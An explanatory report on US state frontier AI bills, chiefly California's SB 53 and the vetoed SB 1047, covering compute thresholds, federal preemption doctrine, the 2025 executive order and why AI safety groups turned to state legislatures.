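# AI safety advocates' turn to state legislatures: reasons, results and costs

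## What is a state frontier AI bill, and when can Washington override it?

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, and US states have filled much of the gap. A small part of their legislation concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build. A state frontier bill puts duties on the developers of these models to reduce catastrophic risks, such as someone making a weapon with a model's expert help or a model escaping its developer's control. Since 2023, the AI safety groups, a handful of advocacy organisations concerned mainly with such risks, have put much of their effort into these bills. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026.

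*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of the bills through June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found four duties in all of them. A developer must assess the dangers of its models, take measures against them, describe its methods in a safety framework, and publish that framework, with redactions if necessary. Many of the bills also require developers to report serious incidents to the state.

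### Compute and revenue thresholds

A court cannot easily apply a phrase like "most capable", so legislators use the amount of computation that went into a model as a proxy for its capability. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that learns from a broad data set, has a general design and adapts to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. That is 100 septillion operations (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *AI at the Frontier*, 2025). A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips running without pause would take about 116 days.

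The threshold is a total number of operations, although some accounts, including CSIS's, describe it in operations per second. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training after the first run), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by counting only the first run. CSIS traces the American threshold to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The European Union's AI Act sets a default threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, and lets regulators designate smaller models too.

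One reason to define frontier models by training compute, according to the staff analysis *SB 53* (2025) from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, is that progress in AI has come mostly from spending more resources on training, so the most advanced models are generally those that need the most computation. Another is that a developer can calculate before a training run whether it will cross the threshold, but can learn what the model can do only afterwards. However, the threshold is fixed while training grows more efficient, so a future model could be dangerous and still fall below it. SB 53 only partly addresses this problem. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

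SB 53 also limits its heavier duties by revenue. These duties, including the safety framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must have had more than $500 million in revenue, counting its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the line at $100 million. A developer that crosses the compute threshold but not the revenue one must still report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a short report on each new model. Only a few companies meet both tests and have the full set of duties. Oddly, a laboratory with billions in investment and nothing yet to sell would have only the lighter duties, regardless of what model it was training.

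The harms covered are also large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

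### Frontier bills and other AI bills

Most state AI legislation does not concern frontier AI. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* (2026) counts nearly 100 AI measures across 38 states, and the Platte Institute's *Changes in AI Regulations* reports that legislators in all 50 states have introduced AI bills within two years. In 2025, about 250 bills in over 40 states dealt with government use of AI alone, according to the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). CSIS's comparison of frontier legislation covers only six state bills, including California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

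The larger group covers chatbots that offer emotional support, deepfakes, pricing software and discrimination. Some states, for example, require employers who screen applicants with automated tools to audit those tools for racial and gender bias. Colorado's AI Act, which critics of state regulation cite most readily, concerns algorithmic discrimination in "high-risk" systems. Such laws often bind the businesses that use an AI system, of which a state may have many thousands, while a frontier bill binds the company that trained the model.

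The difference matters when people cite the total number of state AI bills as evidence of a burden on AI developers. In the essay *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, expects that most of these bills will never pass and that the vast majority of those that do will not meaningfully burden AI developers. He grants that fears of overregulation are legitimate but considers them speculative so far, because the laws now in effect require little. Whether or not he is right, a count of a thousand bills on hiring and deepfakes would not measure the cost of publishing a safety framework.

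### The groups behind the bills

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps to draft the bill, finds witnesses and allies, and answers objections. Legislative staff record the sponsors publicly. The Senate floor analysis of SB 53, in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, lists three organisations under the heading "Source". The bill's author was Senator Scott Wiener. Sponsors are more closely involved in a bill than supporters (Anthropic supported SB 53 but did not sponsor it), but they have no vote, and the legislature may remove provisions they wanted.

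Two of SB 53's three sponsors were safety groups. Encode, which the Assembly committee's analysis calls by its original name, Encode Justice, began as a youth organisation and now campaigns on AI in state capitals and Washington. The Secure AI Project, a newer and smaller group, helps legislators write bills on severe risks from AI. The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, often works with safety groups but is not one itself. It campaigns on incomes and corporate power, an agenda closer to SB 53's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, than to the bill's sections on catastrophe.

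Two other groups come up repeatedly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of SB 1047, is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks. The Center published the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which several hundred experts signed, including heads of major AI companies. The news report *Trump tries to block state AI laws himself* (2025) describes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which does much of its work in Washington, as a group that lobbies for AI regulation.

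### How a state can bind a national company

States hold the police power, a general authority to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. A state can use it to regulate products that reach those residents, wherever the seller is based. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) observes that state AI laws generally apply evenhandedly to in-state and out-of-state firms that serve people in the state. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based in California, but SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where a company is based. A company that dislikes a state's rule can withdraw from the state, though few companies want to give up California.

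A frontier law also has more effect outside its own state than most state rules do. A chatbot company can detect where users are and switch features on or off to suit local law, so it can treat Californians and Texans differently. It cannot do the same with a safety framework, because the framework describes how the company tests and secures a model that it trains once and sells everywhere, and anyone in any state can read it on the company's website. One large state's law may therefore have the effect of a national law that Congress has not enacted.

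The Constitution limits this power even where Congress has not acted. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's authority over interstate commerce, a state may not discriminate against out-of-state business or place a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" relative to the local benefits. The Supreme Court read that limit narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to a California animal-welfare law with large effects on producers in other states. Bullock therefore expects frontier laws to survive. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disagrees, arguing that the laws' safety benefits are too slight to justify the burden.

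### Preemption: express, conflict and field

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sorts the cases by how a court finds that Congress meant to displace state law. A hypothetical state law can illustrate the differences. It requires frontier developers to report any serious safety incident to a state office within five days.

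Express preemption is the simplest case. If Congress passed a law on AI incidents with a clause barring states from enforcing their own reporting requirements, the five-day rule would be unenforceable. The clause's wording would determine which other state provisions it overrides. Courts have settled the meaning of some stock phrases, such as "related to", over decades of litigation, but the reach of an unfamiliar phrase is uncertain. Just Security makes this criticism of the White House's March 2026 proposal to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens".

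Under conflict preemption, a federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, even though Congress has not mentioned state law. Impossibility preemption applies when no one can obey both. For example, a company could not follow the state's five-day rule if a federal statute forbade developers to tell anyone outside one federal agency about an incident for the first ten days. Obstacle preemption applies when a company could obey both laws, but the state law frustrates the purpose of the federal one. If Congress had set a ten-day deadline so that engineers could investigate before writing anything down, a court might hold that the state's shorter deadline frustrated that purpose.

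Field preemption is the broadest kind. It applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that courts infer states may not regulate it at all. If a federal agency licensed frontier developers, inspected them and supervised their response to every incident, it might occupy the field, and the five-day rule would then fall even if it were fully consistent with the federal scheme. Nuclear safety is the standard example, though preempted fields tend to be narrower than they sound. Bullock notes in *AI Federalism* that courts read the Atomic Energy Act to displace state laws that governed the construction and operation of nuclear plants or were motivated by concerns about radiation, but left many other state laws about the same plants in force.

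States start with some advantage in these disputes. Under the presumption against preemption, a court should not read a federal statute as displacing the states' police power unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". The Supreme Court has applied the presumption unevenly, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies to express preemption clauses. Federal law can also preempt more than an express clause covers. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court found that federal car-safety rules impliedly displaced state claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover.

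### Floors, ceilings and moratoria

Political arguments about preemption are less about how courts infer it than about what states can still regulate afterwards. For example, Congress might set a ten-day deadline when one state has the five-day rule discussed earlier and another allows thirty days.

| Federal choice | State with a five-day rule | State with a thirty-day rule | What a developer must do |
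|---|---|---|---|
| Floor preemption | Rule stands | Rule gives way | Report within ten days everywhere, and within five where the stricter state requires it |
| Ceiling preemption | Rule gives way | Rule gives way | Report within ten days everywhere |
| Moratorium with no federal rule | No enforcement while the ban lasts | No enforcement while the ban lasts | Nothing, under either state's rule |

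A floor is a federal minimum that displaces weaker state rules and lets stricter ones stand. A ceiling displaces the stricter ones too, so states can demand neither more nor less than the federal rule does. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period. Congress can pass one alone or attach a federal rule, which makes it work much like a temporary ceiling. The moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 had no federal rule attached. According to Bullock, it would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any law aimed at AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

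Congress can choose how many subjects a federal override covers separately from how strictly it limits states on each one. A federal limit on what states can require in incident reports from frontier developers would leave a state's whistleblower law and its rules on hiring software in force. The House moratorium would have blocked all three kinds of rules.

A state can also choose to defer to a federal rule. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then meet the state's reporting requirement by declaring that it intends to follow the federal standard and doing so.

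### What an executive order can do

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order entitled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal officials, not a statute, and the President cannot give it the force of a statute against the states. Headlines such as LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025) presented the order as an attempt at preemption, but Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, concluded that it "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". This view extends beyond defenders of state regulation. The law firm Baker Botts wrote in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) that the order does not itself invalidate any state AI law, and WilmerHale's *White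 House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) starts from the principle that Congress must generally legislate before federal law can displace state law.

An executive order cannot directly preempt a state law, but a federal regulation can, writes Rik Sehgal, a lawyer for Vermont's legislature, in a briefing for legislators, *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agency must first have authority from Congress to make the regulation. The President's order tells the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, but it is doubtful that the commission has the authority to set one. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, notes that the commission had never before claimed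 significant authority over AI development. He cites Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, who also thought the commission highly unlikely to succeed.

The executive branch is left with lawsuits and funding conditions. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, but the task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal rule. The order also directs agencies to look for grants they might withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws. Such conditions also need authority from Congress, and states could challenge them in court. Bullock still thinks the funding provision is the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, because a state that expects to wait years for its broadband money may drop a bill before a judge rules.

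## Why did safety groups go to the states?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first frontier AI bill in 2023, on the day the US Senate opened its main inquiry into AI. At the time, a US senator who led on the subject was still promising federal regulation. The usual explanation, that safety groups turned to the states when Congress did not pass the law they had asked for, therefore describes 2025 better than 2023.

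### Washington's record, 2023 to early 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that his company and its competitors should face "incredible scrutiny", according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. A month later Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He promised a series of AI Insight Forums, private meetings between senators and outside experts.

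Two other senators, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, had already proposed on 8 September that an independent body license AI developers, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year (outlined in Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). Under their plan, the body could also audit companies, and people could sue companies for harms (law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*). "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal told a hearing the following week (his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*).

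Schumer said more than 60 senators came to the first forum on 13 September to hear Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and others (The Washington Times, 2023). Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the executives loosely endorsed regulation but agreed on little about what form it should take.

Schumer held eight more forums by 6 December. The eighth overall, on "doomsday scenarios", gave safety researchers a direct hearing. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that Schumer began by asking each of the seventeen guests for their p(doom), the probability they put on a catastrophe from advanced AI. The guests included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both warn of such a catastrophe. Apart from the hosts, only two senators attended any of it. The national security forum later that day drew five, so attendance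 had also fallen for less alarming subjects. Senator Mike Rounds, one of the hosts, then said it was time for the committees to take over.

The four hosts published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research, but IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in it. The subject closest to the safety groups' concerns was artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. After nine forums, the hosts still advised committees to define it better, estimate its likelihood and risks, and then develop a policy (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024). The law firm Mintz thought comprehensive legislation unlikely in that Congress, which ended in January 2025 (*Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping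 AI Policy Agenda*, 2024).

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a second bipartisan framework, this one specifically on catastrophic risk. It called for federal oversight of frontier models that might help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Neither framework became law. Hawley and Blumenthal did not introduce a bill requiring tests of advanced AI before release until September 2025 (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation).

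The White House moved faster than Congress. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. A developer could report an alarming result and still release the model. The next president could also revoke the order, and President Trump did so in January 2025. He ordered a new AI Action Plan in its place (Kohler, *Technology Federalism*, 2025).

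### Did the groups wait for Congress to fail?

Wiener introduced his first bill, SB 294, on 13 September 2023, the day of Schumer's first forum and before anyone could have known that the forums would lead mainly to a request for research money. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, mentioned that Congress was weighing two proposals and did not complain about it. On 12 September, Wiener had told TIME that he would ideally have a strong federal scheme and supported the attempts to create one, but that California had often acted when Washington was slow.

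SB 294 was also a low-risk step. It was an intent bill, which states what the legislature intends to do and cannot go through the normal process until its author adds the full text. The bill was less than three pages long and left the compute threshold blank. Wiener planned to collect comments through the autumn and add the details by January. If Congress had passed a strong law before then, he could have dropped the bill and lost little.

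By February 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, his office was more pessimistic about federal action. Its *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* described Congress as "paralyzed" and the future of Biden's order as in doubt. The office judged the odds of federal action correctly, three months before the Senate's roadmap and almost a year before the order was revoked.

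The safety groups' own reasons are harder to establish. Wiener consulted the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, on SB 294, and its founder Paul Christiano endorsed the bill. The advocacy groups publicly joined the effort five months later as sponsors of SB 1047, and their statements did not mention Congress. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that California's government had "an essential role to play" in avoiding AI's most severe risks. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, talked about coordination between government, industry and communities. Press releases seldom give an organisation's full reasoning, but in these documents the argument that California should act because the federal government had failed to comes from Wiener.

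Judging by the timing, safety groups seem to have started working in the states alongside their federal efforts and made the states their main focus later. In the autumn of 2023, some safety researchers were advising Schumer while others were helping Wiener. The two efforts did not compete, since a state bill could serve as a model for a federal one. After January 2025 there was no federal order left to build on. The federal failure therefore better explains why the groups stayed and expanded in the states than why they first went there.

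### The reasons for choosing California

Wiener and his allies first argued for acting in California because so many AI companies are there. His office counted 35 of the world's top 50 in the state, and he told TIME that California's rules would therefore have a global impact. A state can also investigate a company more easily when its staff and records are nearby. Being there also gives the companies influence over the state. Governor Newsom's executive order on AI, issued the same month, called for a "measured approach" that would keep California the world's AI leader.

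California's record also attracted safety groups. Wiener had written the state's 2018 law on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and his office cited it as a precedent. Kohler uses "California Effect" to describe how the state tends to set standards that spread nationally or globally. He counts at least nineteen states that have adopted comprehensive privacy laws since California passed its own in 2018. Safety groups could hope that other states would copy a California AI law or that companies would follow it everywhere.

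A bill also needs a legislator willing to spend time and favours on it. Wiener represented San Francisco and, as KQED noted, had just become chair of the state Senate's budget committee. In Connecticut, state senator James Maroney brought together more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states to work on AI. His bill on algorithmic discrimination died there in 2024, but Colorado legislators used it as the template for the law they passed that May. Maroney's bill did not target frontier AI, but it showed that a proposal could fail in one state and succeed in another, an option not open to a federal bill.

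The groups also thought they had little time. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in support of SB 294 that regulators usually respond after a new technology has done harm, and that this would be unacceptably dangerous with advanced AI. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its measured support of SB 1047. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), it expected serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would deal with catastrophic risk adequately. If that forecast was right, a modest state law in 2025 could be more useful than a strong federal law in 2030. Someone who expected slower progress had more reason to wait for Congress.

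### Sacramento and Congress compared

The larger differences between passing a bill in California and in Congress are the votes it needs, which party holds them, and the calendar. Advocates often say that a state has fewer veto points, meaning stages at which someone can stop a bill, but California's are much the same as those in Congress: committees in two chambers, a vote in each, and an executive who can refuse to sign.

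| | Sacramento | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Lower house | 41 of 80 votes | 218 of 435, if every member votes |
| Upper house | 21 of 40 votes | 60 of 100 to end debate on most bills, then a simple majority |
| Party control in 2023–24 | Democratic supermajorities in both houses | Republican House, narrowly Democratic Senate |
| Last date for a vote | End of August 2024 | End of the two-year Congress, in January 2025 |
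| Executive | Governor may sign, veto or do nothing | President may sign, veto or do nothing |

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate because senators can prolong debate until three-fifths of the chamber votes to end it. Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats in 2023 and 2024. Even with all 51, a frontier AI bill would have needed at least nine Republican votes, and then a majority in the Republican-controlled House. In California, Democrats could pass one without any Republican votes, but doing so was not easy. SB 1047 "squeaked by" in the Assembly, in the words of ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, though a Republican member, Devon Mathis, spoke in its favour.

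California's lawmakers also have to make decisions by fixed deadlines. Legislators voted on hundreds of bills in the last week of the 2024 session, and the governor then had until the end of September to act on them. SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk less than seven months after it was introduced. Committees in both the state legislature and Congress can kill a bill quietly, but a congressional committee can leave one untouched for up to two years.

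A state bill is most vulnerable to opposition from the governor. In Connecticut, industry opponents persuaded Governor Ned Lamont to threaten a veto, which stopped Maroney's bill for the year. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and California's legislature almost never overrides a veto. Groups that chose Sacramento did not need the votes of nine Republicans in the U.S. Senate, but they depended heavily on Newsom, a Democrat.

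The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a safety group in Washington, still focused on Congress. It wrote model legislation to create a federal regulator of frontier AI and took it to congressional offices. The regulator would have had a standards office to keep the compute thresholds up to date, and citizens could have petitioned it to act on new threats. CAIP estimated that this would cost the government about $60 million a year and the whole industry about $1 billion a year. CAIP built a staff of ten over the course of 2024. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had a total of 299 federal lobbyists that year, although they also worked on copyright, electricity, privacy and many other issues.

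CAIP urged Congress to pass its bill immediately but did not expect that to happen. Its main aim was to have a bill ready, and to know the people who could use it, when a crisis made Congress willing to act. Congress did not enact the bill, but this is weak evidence that federal work was hopeless, because CAIP was asking for a new regulator, far more than California's SB 53 later required. A federal bill that only made developers publish their safety frameworks might have done better.

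In May 2025, CAIP estimated that Congress would take at least six to nine months, and possibly much longer, to pass even a bill with strong bipartisan support. At best, Congress would roughly match California's pace on SB 1047. Even on CAIP's optimistic timetable, most of the delay would come after passage, while an agency hired staff and wrote regulations that might take effect by October 2027. A state bill that puts its main duties directly into the statute avoids much of that wait.

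### The case for staying in Washington

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the bill's main concerns, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, were matters of national security and so better suited to federal action. OpenAI stood to gain from leaving the matter to Congress, which moves more slowly, since the bill would have regulated it. But its argument had merit, because the federal government employs the weapons scientists and intelligence analysts who can tell whether a model's answer would help an attacker, and states have few of them. Some national security veterans still supported the bill. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Defense Department's AI centre, said that it dealt with the most dangerous near-term risks "in practical and feasible ways" at the state level.

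Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. Miller and colleagues report that, alongside the forums, senators received the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate, and that the roadmap called for rules for deciding when a powerful model should itself be classified. State legislators have no routine access to classified material. A state can order a developer to test whether its model helps with nuclear weapons, but state officials may not have the clearance to judge the results.

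Opponents also objected that the risk, like the industry, crosses state lines. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wrote that SB 1047 would have meant "one state dictating terms to 49 others". Wiener had presented the same national reach as a reason to act in California, so the two sides disagreed about whether California had the right to set rules that would affect the whole country, not about whether the bill would do so. Wiener partly conceded the point by saying that he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted his own. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he still wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

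Tech Policy Press' *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum* added in February 2025 that states might be less able than the federal government to resist pressure from the AI industry, citing California. Lamont's reversal in Connecticut supports the idea that states yield to such pressure. Whether they yield more than Washington is harder to judge, since Congress had by then passed nothing for the industry to weaken.

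Wiener accepted the objection about staff shortages more readily than any other. He told TIME in 2023 that no California agency could implement his bill "tomorrow", and that the state would have to enlarge an existing agency or create a new one. Federal capacity was greater but also limited. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the federal AI Safety Institute, launched a consortium on AI testing the day Wiener introduced SB 1047. Three months later, the Senate's working group asked Congress for money to clear a maintenance backlog at NIST's buildings.

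## What did SB 1047 attempt, and why was it vetoed?

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to test those models for catastrophic dangers, and barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later, although he agreed with much of what its supporters said about the danger.

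### From SB 294 to SB 1047

Wiener outlined his proposal in SB 294 in September 2023, then introduced it in full as a new bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. A supporter of the bill described its origins on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on anonymous people from the bill's side. The post cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. It also credits the three sponsors with many of the bill's specifics.

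The Center for AI Safety probably supplied the technical expertise, though this is the blog author's guess. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center's Action Fund, wrote the sponsors' public explanation of the final amendments, so the group clearly stayed involved with the bill's text. Encode Justice brought young activists and later recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Economic Security California Action contributed the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The safety groups had not set out to build one, and the blog's author assumes that somebody made a deal to combine both sets of proposals in one bill.

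### What developers would have had to do

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. When the bill was in committee, the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that computation, so no existing model was known to qualify.

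Suppose a developer planned to spend $200 million on computing power for such a model. Before training began, it would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed the protocol. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request.

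After training, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as any of the following:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
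- other harms of comparable severity

Critical harm did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The developer would have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except further training and evaluation.

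The duties continued after release. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model, to the Attorney General. Every year a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance, and from 2026 an independent auditor had to check the company's work and write a report for publication. Operators of large computing clusters also had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' machines.

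Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's main provisions. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for a later one. The developer in the example would have risked $20 million and then $60 million, plus any damages. The state would have had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules, not just that its model was involved in a catastrophe. Most of those rules required reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A court could consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols.

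Reasonable care was already the standard in tort law, the law under which people sue over injuries. Kohler and Klaus (2024) therefore argued in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that SB 1047 mostly clarified an existing duty. The larger change would have been to require tests in advance and let the state act against a company that refused to run them. Under tort law, a company generally decides for itself how much to test, and a court judges that decision after someone has been hurt.

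### What the August amendments changed

Wiener rewrote much of the bill in mid-August, after months of criticism from companies, academics and open-source developers. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes, and the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show which words legislators struck out.

| | Before August 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board to approve its regulations |
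| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to prevent such a risk |
| Yearly filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties for safety violations | Available without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the Division | Published with redactions |
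| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The largest concession was dropping the Frontier Model Division, a specialist regulator that would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited their auditors and advised the Attorney General on violations. The amended bill gave the Division's most important work to an agency with no particular expertise in AI. Other amendments strengthened the bill by bringing the audits forward two years and letting the public read documents that would otherwise have gone only to the state.

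Open-source developers had a more technical complaint, about fine-tuning. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model and fine-tune it. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had pointed out in *SB 1047* (2024) that responsibility moved to the person doing the fine-tuning only after 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that made a model "covered" in the first place, although OpenAI had said that its models began to change their behaviour after about 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text) of fine-tuning. Leaked figures, which the staff treated with some caution, suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A developer might therefore have to answer for changes that it could not test.

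The August text dealt with only part of this. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties, which protected people who modified models but did little for the company that released the original. The text did limit that company's liability more clearly, to harm that its own model had materially enabled.

Anthropic had asked for some of the August changes (Crouse, 2024, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). The company then judged the bill good on balance, but most of the industry did not change its position.

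### The votes and the polls

The Senate first approved the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1 (LegiScan's *Votes*). The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, seven votes more than it needed (California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal*, 2024). Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for it, and seven Democrats joined nine Republicans against it. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9 (FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine over the summer, while Wiener was making the bill easier on developers. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate's August vote met that threshold, but the Assembly's was six short.

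Both sides also claimed public support. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), released on the day of the veto by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted "77% of California voters" in their coalition, but didn't quote the poll's question or name the pollster. Opponents had published their own poll, which Astral Codex Ten mockingly paraphrased as asking people whether they supported a horrible bill that would devastate innovation and create a giant bureaucracy. People from the two sides then agreed on a fairer question, and Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans.

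The last figure, which is 15 points below the sponsors' number, deserves the most weight because opponents helped with the wording. Few respondents can have read the bill, so these results are better evidence that Californians liked the idea of AI safety rules than that they had a view on this bill's rules.

### The split among companies, researchers and politicians

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly against it, alongside trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill, as did several unions, a few start-ups and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. Some of those employees presumably worked for firms that were lobbying for a veto.

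Three of the largest developers opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with some opponents' claim that it was regulatory capture, a scheme by large companies to burden their smaller rivals with rules. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made a better argument against an early version in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It complained that developers would have to certify a model's safety before they could test it, and could face prosecution for perjury if they were wrong. The later text contained neither provision. The group also argued that computer code is protected speech, so a law that delayed a model's release would violate the First Amendment. No change to the bill could fully meet that objection, and no court ruled on it because the bill never took effect.

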